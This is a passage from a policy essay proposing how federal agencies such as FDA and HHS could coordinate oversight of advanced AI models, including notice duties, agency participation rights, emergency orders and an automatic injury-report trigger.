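Health regulators should probably take part mainly through their own right to join. To keep twelve agencies from joining every case, the law could require a short written reason and limit the right to seeing the relevant file and putting one question on the agenda. Giving an agency a vote would require a separate decision. The core members could end an agency's participation, but only by a recorded vote with reasons that Congress could read.

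An agency can't use that right if it doesn't know a case exists. The core would have to send a brief notice of each new model, major update and serious finding to one cleared official at every listed agency. The core could report that a model had passed a biological threshold without describing the laboratory work. FDA would also need to know which hospital products used the model, or it couldn't tell whether an update concerned it.

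*NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) compares two environmental laws and concludes that lawmakers should decide how much agencies coordinate separately for each function. The mixed design can follow that advice. Many agencies could report harm and raise alarms, a few could test dangerous abilities, and one official could sign an emergency order. The affected regulators would then help decide how long the order lasts.

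The design also has to handle unexpected dangers. Sah and Stiglitz noted that a complicated organisation can always do at least as well as a simple one in the conditions it was built for, but may do worse when those conditions change. A trigger written for pathogens and heart attacks won't help with a danger nobody has listed. A yearly meeting of all the sectoral regulators, with the right to propose new triggers, would be an easy way to find some of the gaps.

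A president could still tell HHS not to call itself in. The best protection against that is an automatic trigger, such as ten serious injury reports in 30 days involving the same version of a model. HHS couldn't block the trigger by staying silent, but the trigger would work only if hospitals and device makers recorded which version they were using.
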